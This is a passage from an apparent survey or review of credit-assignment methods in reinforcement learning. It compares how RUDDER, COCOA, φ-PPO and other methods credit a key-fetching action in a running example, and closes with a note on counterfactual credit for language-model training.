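The other two ratings seem too harsh. Suppose the running example had one more step before the key, and the agent takes the key with probability p. RUDDER's ideal reward for taking the key would then be 4 × (1 − p), which is 3.6 when p is 0.1 and 0.4 when p is 0.9, so it satisfies normality. The reward would double if the door paid twice as much, so it also satisfies effect scaling. A trained network may well fail to learn these rewards when the noise is 100 times larger than the signal, so "partly" would be a better rating than "no".

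Li and colleagues rate the decision transformer's attention weights, which can't connect an action to a later reward. The hindsight probability would be fairer to rate, but it would still fail the first criterion, because an agent asked for 10 points in the running example leaves the key, as though leaving it had produced the apples.

COCOA's rating for power is surprising, because COCOA gives the key exactly the right credit. SkillLuck illustrates a possible reason. If the agent still chooses its last action at random, both branches earn half a point on average. An advantage-based method therefore gives the skill branch no extra credit, although that branch would be worth more to a better agent. Li and colleagues count such cases as missed causes. This mostly just delays learning, because the advantage appears once the agent has learned the last action.

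Neither of the two unrated families meets all of these criteria. Temporal value transport fails admissibility, since a missed ball can get as much credit as a catch, and efficiency, since it adds to the total reward. It also fails normality, because the value it sends to the key doesn't depend on how often the agent takes the key. Synthetic returns also fail efficiency because they change the total reward, and they give the key no credit if the image at the door shows the key. Otherwise, their baseline makes the key's credit shrink as taking it becomes routine and grow with the door's reward, so they satisfy normality and effect scaling.

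### Cause relative to what

Causal credit depends on what an action is compared with. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step task in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. When the baseline is a random agent, almost every step gets similar credit, because a random agent would probably fail at any of them. When the baseline is an agent that can already walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. In both cases, picking up the key gets about as much credit as unlocking the door, although it brings no immediate reward.

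Even φ-PPO doesn't always remove luck from a single episode. Its simulator reuses recorded events only while the state and action match the recording. In the running example, if the state shows the key, changing the first action changes every later state, so the simulator redraws whether there are apples. With equal chances of taking or leaving the key, taking it would get a credit of 4.5 in an episode with apples and −0.5 in one without. The average is again 2, but reusing the same apples would have given 2 in both episodes.

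Rerunning an episode also requires a simulator that can restart from any state. Researchers who train language models often lack one, and some use another model to estimate what would have happened. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes C3, a method that replaces one turn of a conversation with a default and estimates how much the final reward would fall. The survey warns that the score depends on the chosen default and on the model that generates the rest of the conversation. It raises a similar concern about methods that judge each step in hindsight, because knowing how an episode ended isn't enough to separate luck from cause.
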